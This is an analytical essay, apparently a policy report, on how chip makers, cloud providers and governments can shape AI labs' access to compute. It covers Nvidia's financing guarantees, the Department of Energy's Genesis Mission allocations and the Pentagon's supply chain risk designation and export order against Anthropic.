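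In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law in connection with its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. China had approved the purchase on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. The regulator gave few details and made the announcement during trade talks with the United States. American export controls had also by then barred Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, so the finding is poor evidence of how Nvidia treats the labs it can freely supply.

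### Why favoritism is harder to prove than a cutoff

A delay is harder to prove in court than a suspension. When Amazon suspended Parler, Parler could show a judge the notice and the date its service stopped. A lab that suspects a supplier of making it wait has no such notice, so it has to show that the supplier treated it worse than other customers. To do that, it needs to know when they ordered, what they paid and whether their data centers were ready, but it doesn't have the supplier's records.

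Suppose two neoclouds each order 10,000 chips from Nvidia in January, and the first receives them in June and the second in September. The second may have chosen a rack that was harder to build, had trouble getting electricity, or taken longer to produce its customer list. Nvidia may also have examined that list more strictly because it disliked one of the names. Every reason Nvidia gave for the delay could then be true, even though the second neocloud waited three months longer because of one customer.

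A regulator could demand the supplier's order book and compare how long similar customers waited. This might work well for hundreds of small buyers, but there are only a handful of frontier labs, and they order different chips in different amounts on different terms, so there may be no similar customers to compare.

In November 2026 Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, might have set aside chips for small AI startups when larger buyers would have taken them. Lütke had heard this second-hand and had not verified it, according to IBTimes UK's *Shopify CEO Admits No Insider Knowledge* (2026). If the story is true, Huang may have helped those startups and their customers, but the startups' supply would have depended on one executive's good will, and they couldn't have known how long it would last.

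### Lending money as a way to allocate chips

A neocloud pays for most of its chips with loans, so if it can't borrow, it can't take delivery, however early it ordered. Lenders want to know who will repay them if the neocloud's tenants leave. A chip maker with good credit can offer to cover part of the lenders' losses. By doing this for only some neoclouds, it influences which ones will have capacity to rent out.

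Nvidia does this on such a scale that The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds*, published in October 2026, compares it to a central bank. By Parekh's summary, Nvidia had disclosed as much as $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments by its July quarter, including promises to pay landlords if tenants default and to buy computing capacity. That figure is the most Nvidia might have to pay, and it may end up paying little of it. Nvidia had also invested, or agreed to invest, more than $7 billion directly in AI cloud companies, which helps them cover the part of the price that banks won't finance.

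In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to support a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which SB Energy will build and OpenAI will lease for 20 years. The first part should open in 2028. Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that Nvidia would owe money only if OpenAI defaulted or became insolvent. SB Energy would first have to try to find another tenant at the same price, and then try to sell the site. Nvidia would cover the remaining shortfall up to $105 billion, and OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia. Dina describes this as a guarantee of the buildings' value, not the rent, but according to Nvidia's blog post, its support also covers defined portions of the lease and power payments.

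In return, OpenAI can use only Nvidia's hardware in the first 4.25 gigawatts, slightly more than half of the campus. Nvidia (2026) also has an option on the other 3.75 gigawatts, so OpenAI will have to find somewhere else for the AMD and Broadcom chips it has ordered. Nvidia argues that frontier labs have plenty of demand but lack the long credit history that lenders want, and that its guarantee solves this problem. It denies that the arrangement is circular financing, because OpenAI will pay the lease. Even so, Nvidia chose to help OpenAI build this campus, and a competitor without such a guarantee might have to pay more for a loan or build later.

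Nvidia's help may matter even more to companies in trouble. In October, the Australian neocloud Firmus dropped its planned stock market listing because of weak investor interest. Later that month, Dina reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Firmus.

Huang resigned on November 12, after weeks of controversy over issues including where Nvidia's chips had ended up. The same day, Gioino (2026), in *That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was*, reported doubts about Nvidia's support for neoclouds. Signed guarantees bind Nvidia regardless of who runs it, so the neoclouds had more reason to worry about future deals than existing ones. The following week, interim chief executive Colette Kress told analysts that Nvidia would take "a very strong look" at which companies to help with financing. Kress also explained that the Ohio guarantee takes effect only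 once the financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Huang's resignation had made borrowing less certain for many compute providers at once, which also created uncertainty for the labs that rent from them.

Broadcom and Google have similar influence over Anthropic's leased TPU systems. Epoch AI reports that investors committed $34.5 billion in loans to buy the racks. Broadcom backs $30 billion of this, though the most it could owe is reportedly $29 billion. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest backed portion, $24 billion, but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't back. The backed lenders are also repaid first, so Broadcom's backing accounts for at most the 2.75 percentage point difference, or $660 million a year on $24 billion.

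If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The five data centers for these systems have separate loans of about $15.2 billion, and Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack, the intermediary between the builders and Anthropic, fails to pay its rent. Google could then take over Fluidstack's lease at one of the sites, Lake Mariner. These defaults could therefore let two companies that profit from TPUs decide who uses the machines and at least one of the buildings. As long as everyone pays, nothing public suggests that the guarantees let either company interfere with Anthropic's work. Investors lent $4.5 billion with no guarantee, so Anthropic could probably have raised more without Broadcom, at a higher price.

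### When there are chips to spare

Reports in The Information give mixed evidence about the current compute shortage. *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that companies that rent and resell compute were finding it harder to get enough, so some had started to buy chips. But *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. In early December, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* quoted brokers who said that some AI startups were quietly looking for tenants for their servers.

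*Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the brokers saw one well-known startup reselling capacity even though its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. They also saw prices on some multi-year leases fall by 30 to 40 percent within a few weeks, and server makers cutting prices and delivering sooner. Several published indexes of rental prices had stayed fairly steady, but they rely mostly on neoclouds and leave out much of the hyperscalers' business. Both sets of figures may also be right, because a customer who expects chips to be cheaper next year will still rent them for a month at today's price but will want a large discount to sign for three years.

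Nvidia may have had more chips than buyers well before December. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that, months before Huang resigned, large cloud companies were balking at Nvidia's prices while large supplies of wafers and memory were on their way to the company. Huang responded by financing more of the smaller cloud companies, which would then buy the chips. The Journal's account fits a simple explanation, in which Nvidia had too much stock and lent its credit to customers who would take it. Some commentators concluded instead that Nvidia had created an artificial shortage to keep prices high, but this is speculation. Either way, Nvidia was choosing who got chips by choosing whom to finance, when it could have cut the price and sold to anyone.

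A surplus removes much of a supplier's power to hurt a lab by making it wait. If the lab can rent equivalent chips elsewhere within weeks, the delay *d* in the calculation above is close to zero. The lab also has less reason to fear a threatened cutoff.

Small labs benefit most from spare capacity, since a few hundred chips from a startup may be all they need. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips, and spare chips from several startups in different cities would be a poor substitute. Anthropic recently got a bargain on capacity that SpaceX's AI unit had bought and didn't need, but even that came from a company Anthropic already depended on. A surplus of this year's chips also doesn't guarantee anyone a place in line for next year's.

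The fall in prices also makes lenders more cautious, so weaker neoclouds need Nvidia's guarantees more just as labs have less trouble finding chips. If those neoclouds can't borrow this winter, they will open fewer data centers in 2027 and 2028. A lab that put off signing long leases because compute was cheap could then have to wait again, behind customers who had signed.

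## When the government funder also supplies the computers

A small lab that can't sign a long lease can sometimes use chips at a government computing center. If the agency that funds the lab's research also runs the center, it has a funder's power over the lab's money and a cloud company's power over the machines the lab uses, the lab's usage records and its place in the queue.

### Money, credits and machine time

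In October 2026 the US Department of Energy made 12 research awards totaling $159 million, or about $13 million each (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). If a lab spent one whole award on chips at $5 per chip-hour, about what Anthropic first paid SpaceX, it could rent 100 chips for three years. It could rent them from Amazon, switch to CoreWeave a year later, or buy its own. If the Department stopped paying halfway through, the lab would be short of money, but it might have savings, another donor or a few months left on a lease.

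A grant of machine time is an allowance of hours on a particular computer. The lab can't keep the hours past their expiry date, sell them or use them anywhere else. Cloud credits are more flexible because the lab can choose how to use them, but only with the company that issued them.

| | Money | Cloud credits | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the lab can use it | Any supplier | One company | One center, often one machine |
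| What the lab has left if the grant stops | Savings, chips it bought, leases it prepaid | The files it has copied | The files it has copied |
| Who sees detailed usage records | The supplier | The cloud company | The center, and so the funder |

Governments still have good reasons to give labs computer time. They have already paid for the machines, and computer time is harder to misspend than money. A lab can also use a much bigger machine than it could afford to rent for long. Lux, a new AI supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is open to paying customers as well as government projects. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months. Each node is a server with eight chips, so this is enough to run 3,200 chips for eighteen days. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which operates Lux, says no other system offers so many chips without a long reservation.

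### From proposal to renewal

INCITE is the Department's main program for awarding time on its largest open-science computers. It allocates up to 60 percent of the hours on Frontier, at Oak Ridge, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Each award cycle takes a year.

| Step | What happens | Who can use discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, in spring | Researchers request hours and show that their software runs well on the machine | The program, which writes the call |
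| Review, in summer and fall | Center staff check the software, and outside scientists judge the research | The reviewers |
| Award, around November | Each successful project gets a number of hours for the next calendar year | INCITE's managers and the centers' leaders |
| Scheduling | Software decides whose job runs next | The center, which writes the rules and grants exceptions |
| Usage reports, each quarter | The project describes its progress, and the center compares hours used with hours awarded | The center, which can block a project that doesn't report |
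| Renewal, each year | A project with a multi-year award asks for its next year's hours | INCITE's managers and the centers' leaders |

Scheduling leaves the least room for favoritism, because the rules are public and mechanical. Under Frontier's published rules as of 2025, jobs generally ran in the order users submitted them, with adjustments for job size and overuse. The software treated a job that needed at least 60 percent of the machine as if it had already waited eight days, and one that needed at least 20 percent as if it had waited four. A project that had used up its hours could keep running jobs, but the software treated them as 30 days newer than they were, or a year newer once the project passed 125 percent of its award. Oak Ridge could also take back hours from an INCITE project that had fallen far behind in using them.

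None of these penalties depends on who the researchers are or what they have found, but exceptions can. A center can reserve part of a machine for one project or raise a job's priority on request, and its leaders can award some hours at their discretion without waiting for the annual review. Department officials award more time through another program, ALCC, which favors work on the Department's energy mission and can be used to respond to national emergencies.

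These routes can work very fast. In March 2020 the White House helped set up a consortium to offer supercomputers for research on COVID-19, and the Department's centers were soon running the consortium's projects without the usual months of review. Few people would object to that use, but it shows that officials in Washington can put the machines to work on any priority within weeks.

### The Genesis Mission

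President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In the order, Trump made the energy secretary responsible for setting priorities and allowed the secretary to put a "senior political appointee" in charge of daily operations. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, directs the mission.

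The order told the secretary to "identify" computers that the government and its partners already had. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, concludes from this and from the program's budget that Genesis mostly redirects existing resources. As Lockwood understands it, the Department took the $293 million it offered in March 2026 from its offices' research budgets and then had those offices compete to get it back. Gil has disputed reports that the Department is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If Lockwood is right, a research group whose budget was fairly secure now has to satisfy the mission's reviewers to keep it.

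The mission's shared platform includes the American Science Cloud, which connects the national laboratories' computers, data and AI models. Department of Energy slides from March 2026 list 17 initial infrastructure partners, including the computing centers at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley, and show commercial cloud companies among the platform's resources. Authentication, access control and allocations form a common layer. The central software for AI agents has a component for "telemetry & control", where telemetry means automatic reporting of what a system is doing. A group of experts from across the Department was drawing up a plan for vetting users.

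Such a platform could let one office exercise all three kinds of control over compute by refusing access, watching usage and setting priorities. A single login is convenient for researchers, but if it becomes the only way in, whoever can cancel it could shut a group out of Oak Ridge, Argonne and the partner clouds at once. The Department describes the platform as federated, so for now the centers still operate their own machines.

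GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that the first funding round gave 342 organizations access to the platform. Scientific Computing World's *US energy department unveils first wave of Genesis Mission AI research projects* counts 157 companies, 142 universities, 16 national laboratories, 13 nonprofits and 14 others among these organizations, which are taking part in the first 278 projects. By October the Department of Energy had 297 projects. The Department's *Request Resources* directs award winners to apply separately for access to the platform and its AI models.

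In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in commitments from the mission's partners. These include computing time and credits, cloud infrastructure, access to AI models, expertise and direct funding, but the Department gave no breakdown. The total is modest by the standards of frontier labs. Starting this month, Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX that much about every eight days.

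The partners include many of the companies that already supply the leading labs, and several of the labs themselves. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) names the cloud providers Amazon, CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle; the chip makers Nvidia and AMD; and the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A university that uses its Genesis credits on Amazon's cloud depends on the Department for the credits and on Amazon for the machines, so either could end its access.

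### The machines and their makers

The Department has named several new supercomputers for the mission. In early December 2026, only one of the four best known is running.

| Machine | Laboratory | Size | Main companies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AMD chips | AMD, HPE | Running |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia chips | Nvidia, Oracle | Not running; planned for 2026 |
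| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia chips | Nvidia, Oracle | Not running |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | To be announced | AMD, HPE | Due in 2028 |

Lux entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, at number 14 on November 16. Four days later, Amir (2026) described it as the first Genesis machine to go live in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. The Department of Energy had promised Equinox for 2026, with construction to begin immediately, in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). But in the summer of 2026, Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages". StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* gives the date for Discovery. Meanwhile, Genesis projects can use older machines, including Aurora.

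AI labs that use the national laboratories' computers therefore still depend on the companies that supply everyone else. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that Lux and Discovery are part of a $1 billion deal with AMD. The Department's nuclear weapons agency has announced that two more machines, planned for Los Alamos National Laboratory, will use Nvidia's chips in systems built by HPE (NNSA, 2026). An AI lab that moved from Microsoft's cloud to Solstice would no longer depend on Microsoft but would still need Nvidia. It would also have Oracle as a supplier, as OpenAI does.

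These companies can also help decide who uses the public machines. AMD shared the cost of Lux, and only half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to Genesis. The other half is for paying customers. AMD uses some of those hours for its own development and testing, and it offers some to new partners of its choosing. The Department also promised "shared computing power between government and industry" at Argonne but did not announce how it would divide the hours.

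Oracle's role in Lux seems to have changed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory originally announced that Lux would use Oracle's cloud infrastructure (*ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers*, 2025). Lockwood noticed that references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026. Oak Ridge now describes itself as the operator, so a Genesis project on Lux probably doesn't need Oracle's cooperation.

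### What the mission can control today

A 2026 slide deck from the Department of Energy puts its supercomputers at about 230 megawatts. OpenAI had 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025, more than eight times as much. The true gap is probably wider, because the Department's figure must include computers it hasn't built. The same slide lists more than 4 zettaflops, or 4,000 exaflops, of low-precision computing. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) That is over a hundred times the 40 exaflops that Lux reaches at its lowest precision, and the Department has nothing close to that in operation. The total probably includes Solstice, though Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* puts Solstice alone at 200 megawatts, which would leave only about 30 megawatts for everything else.

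Lux is rated at 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, equal to about 10,000 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, more than 170 times as many. The half of Lux reserved for Genesis has about five times the computing power the Korean ministry offered a single team.

That half comes to 1.75 million node-hours a year, or 14 million chip-hours. If the chips achieved 34 percent of their rated 8-bit speed, the whole year's supply would provide

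14,000,000 × 3,600 × (5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.34 ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations

All the Genesis hours on Lux for a year would fall slightly short of the 10²⁶ operations that triggered reporting under President Biden's order, even if they were all spent on one model. An equal split among 297 projects would give each the use of five or six chips.

The Genesis Mission can't stop OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind by withholding computer time, because none of them needs it, though the government can reach them in other ways, through the law and their suppliers. The Mission has much more power over researchers who have no other computers to use. A university group that built its software for the Frontier supercomputer and depends on a Genesis award could lose its budget and its computer together, while a company with its own machines would lose only a project.

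Solstice could change this somewhat. With 100,000 Blackwell chips, it would be large enough to train several serious models at once, and small labs might come to rely on it. If the Department opened it to outside AI developers, the Department would have a common point of control over all of them. But Solstice isn't running yet, and the leading labs' own capacity has been growing severalfold each year, so it may look much smaller by comparison when it opens.

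### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Factories are supercomputing centers with staff who help businesses and researchers use them. The EU had chosen 19 by October 2025. EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Commission, national governments and industry groups, pays part of the cost of each machine and awards a matching share of its computing time. The host country or its partners award the rest under their own rules, so a lab that EuroHPC turned down might still get time on the same computer from a national government.

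EuroHPC reserves its AI Factory access for startups, small firms and other companies with innovative projects. Small requests get quick, simple checks. Outside experts judge large ones on innovation, likely impact and the quality of the plan. Europe divides the decisions more widely than the United States does, but it buys from the same chip makers. Its next big machine, LUMI-AI, is due in Finland in 2027. Bull, which the French government recently renationalized, will build it (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*), but the AI chips will come from AMD (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*).

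Britain's AI Research Resource began with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The science ministry sets the resource's priorities, and the public research funder UKRI runs many of the competitions for access. These weigh scientific quality, the need for so much compute and the fit with national goals. In January 2025 a plan written for the government recommended program directors with "significant autonomy" to hand out large amounts of compute quickly, on the model of DARPA. That would make decisions faster and bolder, but a minister who wanted to influence an award would have fewer people to persuade.

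### Five labs and a milestone

A program of this kind might have five labs and a government center of 10,000 H100s. Each lab would start with 1,000 chips, and the program manager would hold back the other 5,000. After six months, each lab that had met its milestone of halving the compute needed to train a standard test model would get another 1,000. Genesis has a similar rule for its smaller awards, worth $500,000 to $750,000. The Department decides after six months, or nine if the team asks for more time, whether a project may compete for a larger award.

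Lab C reduces the compute by 30 percent, but the reviewers find that its method stops working on larger models. The manager makes an honest and sensible decision to withhold the extra chips and lend them to a lab that can use them.

Lab D reaches 48 percent. The manager has just given Lab B its chips at 47 percent because the reviewers said its method was promising and the shortfall was trivial. But Lab D's director has been criticizing the administration on television. A senior official calls to ask why the program rewards labs that miss their targets, and the manager decides to hold Lab D to the full 50 percent.

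Labs C and D get the same letter saying they haven't met the milestone and won't receive more chips. Both statements are true of both labs. Lab D could show unequal treatment only by pointing to Lab B's result, which it has never seen because the labs report to the funder and not to one another. The official never had to order a cutoff or mention the television interviews.

The decision also makes Lab D likely to fail again. Suppose the second milestone, six months later, requires a training run of 4.32 million chip-hours. A lab with 2,000 chips can finish in 90 days and spend the other three months testing the model and fixing its faults. Lab D, with 1,000 chips, needs 180 days, so it finishes just as the reviewers arrive. If anything goes wrong, it misses the milestone, and reviewers who don't know about the official's decision may reasonably recommend dropping the lab.

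A lab with cash could have avoided this by renting another 1,000 chips for 90 days, but a lab can't use an allowance of hours at the government center to rent chips from anyone else. At $5 per chip-hour, the rental would cost $10.8 million, which is a lot for a small lab but less than one of the Department's larger Genesis awards.

The Department of Energy has already used a review of its grants in this way. In October 2025 it canceled about $7.6 billion in awards to 223 energy projects, saying the projects were not economically viable or did not do enough for the country's energy needs. Nearly all of them were in states that had voted against Trump. Some recipients sued over seven of the grants, and in January 2026 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that the Department had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Government lawyers had conceded that officials chose which grants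 to cancel largely by the politics of the recipients' states.

With 223 projects and a list of states, anyone could see the pattern. Lab D would have only one letter about one missed target.

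## How governments can act on labs through their suppliers

The Department of Energy can pressure a lab that needs its grants or its machines. A government can also pressure a lab that uses neither, by giving orders to the companies that sell the lab chips, rent it data centers or buy its models. Three legal powers matter most in the United States. In 2026 the Trump administration used the first two against Anthropic and threatened to use the third, but this did not cut off Anthropic's compute.

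| Power | Main statute | Who has to obey | What the government can require | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain risk designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Pentagon buyers and their contractors | Keeping a company's products out of certain defense systems | A lawsuit in federal court |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Anyone exporting controlled goods, software or technology | A license before the export | A license application, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds |
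| Priorities and allocations | Defense Production Act of 1950, Title I | Companies in the United States | Filling the government's orders before anyone else's | A request to the Commerce Department for an exception, then a lawsuit |

### Supply chain risk designations

Section 3252 lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of contracts for *national security systems*, such as the computers used for intelligence, weapons and military command. The secretary can also tell a contractor not to use a subcontractor in such a system. Before doing either, the secretary must get a recommendation from senior officials based on a risk assessment, and find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

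Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) explain in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that to designate a company a supply chain risk, the government must find that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. They knew of no earlier case against an American company, though the government had used the power against foreign firms such as Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei.

The Pentagon used a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, against Anthropic. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, explains that challenges under that law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. So Anthropic had to fight the same decision in two courts. Both laws concern what the government and its contractors put into government systems, and neither plainly lets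 the Pentagon tell a cloud company whom it may rent computers to.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under terms that restricted its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), a dispute began that fall, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on its internal platform GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those two. Anthropic later argued in a court petition, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that Claude was not safe for lethal autonomous warfare and that the law on mass surveillance was out of date.

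The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations, stating that no vendor may "insert itself into the chain of command" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the two exceptions covered broad kinds of use and gave the company no part in operational decisions. The Pentagon's worry is reasonable for software that soldiers rely on, since a commander can't stop mid-operation to argue about a contract. A statement from the America First Policy Institute makes a similar argument about the uncertainty such restrictions create (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). But the Pentagon could have dealt with that worry by buying from another supplier.

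Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. It refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced on X that the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

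The formal notice was much narrower. In a March 4 letter, quoted in Anthropic's complaint and reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, Hegseth wrote that using Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's "covered systems" presented a supply chain risk. Amodei concluded that the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their military contracts. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the matter and that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Google and Amazon came to the same conclusion.

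On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

### Whether the broad version would have cost Anthropic its clouds

If Anthropic's suppliers had obeyed Hegseth's announcement literally, the company would have lost nearly all its compute. Its main suppliers, Amazon and Google, both work for the military, as does Microsoft, and renting out computers is commercial activity. Moving between these clouds would not have helped, because the announcement covered all three companies.

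But Mortlock and colleagues concluded that Hegseth's announcement exceeded the plain terms of Section 3252, which covers only products and services bound for the Pentagon. A cloud company that ignored the announcement would have had a strong defense in court.

A supplier would also have had money at stake. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in total. Anthropic has since committed to pay Google alone more than 13 times that amount. Google and Amazon also had investments in Anthropic to protect.

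Lockheed Martin's incentives were very different from Amazon's. Amazon would have been giving up one of its largest customers. Lockheed gets most of its revenue from the US government and could easily replace Claude, which was only one of several AI models it used. O'Brien and Toropin report that Lockheed said it would follow Trump's and Hegseth's direction and look to other providers, and that it expected minimal effect on its work.

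So Anthropic probably would not have lost its cloud providers under the broad version, at least not quickly. The Pentagon would have had to frighten the cloud companies into giving up more than the law required. That was possible, because they also need the government's approval for mergers, permits and exports. Mortlock and colleagues warned that officials might enforce the announcement informally, or threaten to designate other companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. A less profitable lab whose supplier depended heavily on defense work could easily have lost its access to computing.

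Anthropic's supply of compute still grew. Ten weeks after Hegseth's announcement, SpaceX agreed to lease Colossus 1 to Anthropic, even though the US government was SpaceX's largest customer at the time.

### The court cases

Anthropic sued in March, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco blocked the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk under Section 3252. CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reports that the ruling also halted Trump's instruction to the other federal agencies. The order left the Pentagon free to lawfully stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Lin, 2026).

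The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the parallel designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military technology in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The United States was fighting Iran at the time. The judges could call the risk contained partly because Anthropic still had its commercial customers and cloud providers. That would have been harder if Amazon and Google had obeyed Hegseth's announcement.

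On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reports that Lin permanently blocked the Section 3252 designation, finding that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process.

Administration officials then sent different messages about Anthropic. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic." The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that the company was still a designated supply chain risk, as Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Both statements could be true because Lin's ruling had not affected the second designation.

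The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work.

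The judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 law covers attempts to "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system so as to "deny" its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and similar actors in mind. The majority read "manipulate" as operating or controlling something with skill, and "deny" as declining to allow something. To the majority, the important thing was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was about secret subversion. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

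That reading could also affect the companies that supply compute. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit for breaking Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance. If Microsoft told the Pentagon that it would enforce the same rule against it, the Pentagon might have grounds to designate the company. CCIA warns that technology companies in general face this kind of uncertainty. A cloud company that wants defense work now has a reason to write fewer restrictions into its contracts, or to avoid enforcing the ones it has.

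On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also argued that the Pentagon had cited urgency in a single sentence to skip the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The Pentagon declined to comment on the petition.

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was apparently still pending when Morse wrote on November 20. Unless the court has acted since, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under the 2018 law but not under Section 3252.

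### Export controls

The US Commerce Department can require a license to export certain goods, software or technology, either by publishing a rule or by writing privately to one company. In some cases, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, called a *deemed export*.

In April 2025, the US Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export restrictions. Competing Chinese labs that had no dealings with the US government all lost the same source of new chips at once. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. The government reversed its decision that summer.

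American export rules cover many chips made abroad with American tools or software, so the Commerce Department can limit what TSMC in Taiwan makes for Chinese customers. But a chip that goes from Nvidia to an Amazon data center in Indiana normally falls outside these rules, because nobody exports it. The department therefore can't easily use them to stop an American lab from renting machines in the United States, though it can more easily restrict what the lab sells.

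A company that wants to challenge an export order has few options. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which courts usually review whether an agency acted reasonably. The company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or went beyond the powers Congress gave it. If it ignores the order during the challenge, it risks heavy fines, and its employees risk prison for deliberate violations.

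### The order of June 12

In June 2026, Anthropic's most capable models included Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that followed. It ended on June 12, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a license to provide either model to any "foreign person" anywhere.

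Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*. Blocking users in other countries would not have been enough, because the export rules generally define a foreign person as anyone who isn't a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee, wherever they are. Anthropic would have had to check the status of every user, including each employee of its business customers. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, after 18 days.

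The order restricted access to two models but left Anthropic's compute at Amazon and Google running, so the company could still train models and sell its older ones. If the government had instead ordered the cloud companies to close Anthropic's accounts, the company's research and all its products would have stopped at once.

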